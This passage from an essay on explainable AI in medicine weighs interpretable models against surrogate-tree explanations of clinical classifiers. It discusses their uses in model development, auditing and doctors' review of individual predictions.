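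The evidence from medicine partly supports her. Wang and colleagues report several studies in anaesthesia in which a simple regression approached or matched the performance of complex models, but they warn that readable models may be 5 to 10% worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. The "alive" case is also a weaker argument for surrogates than it seems. A small tree trained directly on the patients' outcomes would almost certainly have split on the same variable first, and a routine check of each input against the outcome would almost certainly have found it too.

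### Where surrogates still have a use

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with developing and auditing models. Surrogates suit these uses better because the explanation only has to show the developer a suspicious pattern, which the developer can then test by retraining the classifier without the variable involved.

An auditor can do something similar without access to the classifier's internals. If trees for many patients split on the hospital ward or the type of insurance, the auditor can change those values in the records and query the classifier again. But a developer could build a classifier whose surrogate explanations mislead an auditor, so an audit also needs direct tests and, where possible, access to the model and its training data.

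Rudin's alternative also isn't always available. A hospital may have bought its classifier as part of a larger records system, or the classifier may read images or free text, for which readable models are harder to build. The hospital can still refuse to use the classifier, and probably should if a simple score performs as well on its own patients. But if the classifier is clearly better and the hospital keeps it, a doctor who disagrees with a prediction will want some way to examine it. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that when a recommendation differs sharply from what the doctor expects, an explanation lets the doctor check whether the factors behind the recommendation make medical sense.

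Explaining a single patient's prediction is the hardest use to defend, because it depends on one tree being right about that patient. Besides checking the tree's conditions and whether its prediction matches the classifier's, the hospital could show how often the classifier has been right for similar patients. This would provide the reliability information that Doctor XAI's users asked for.
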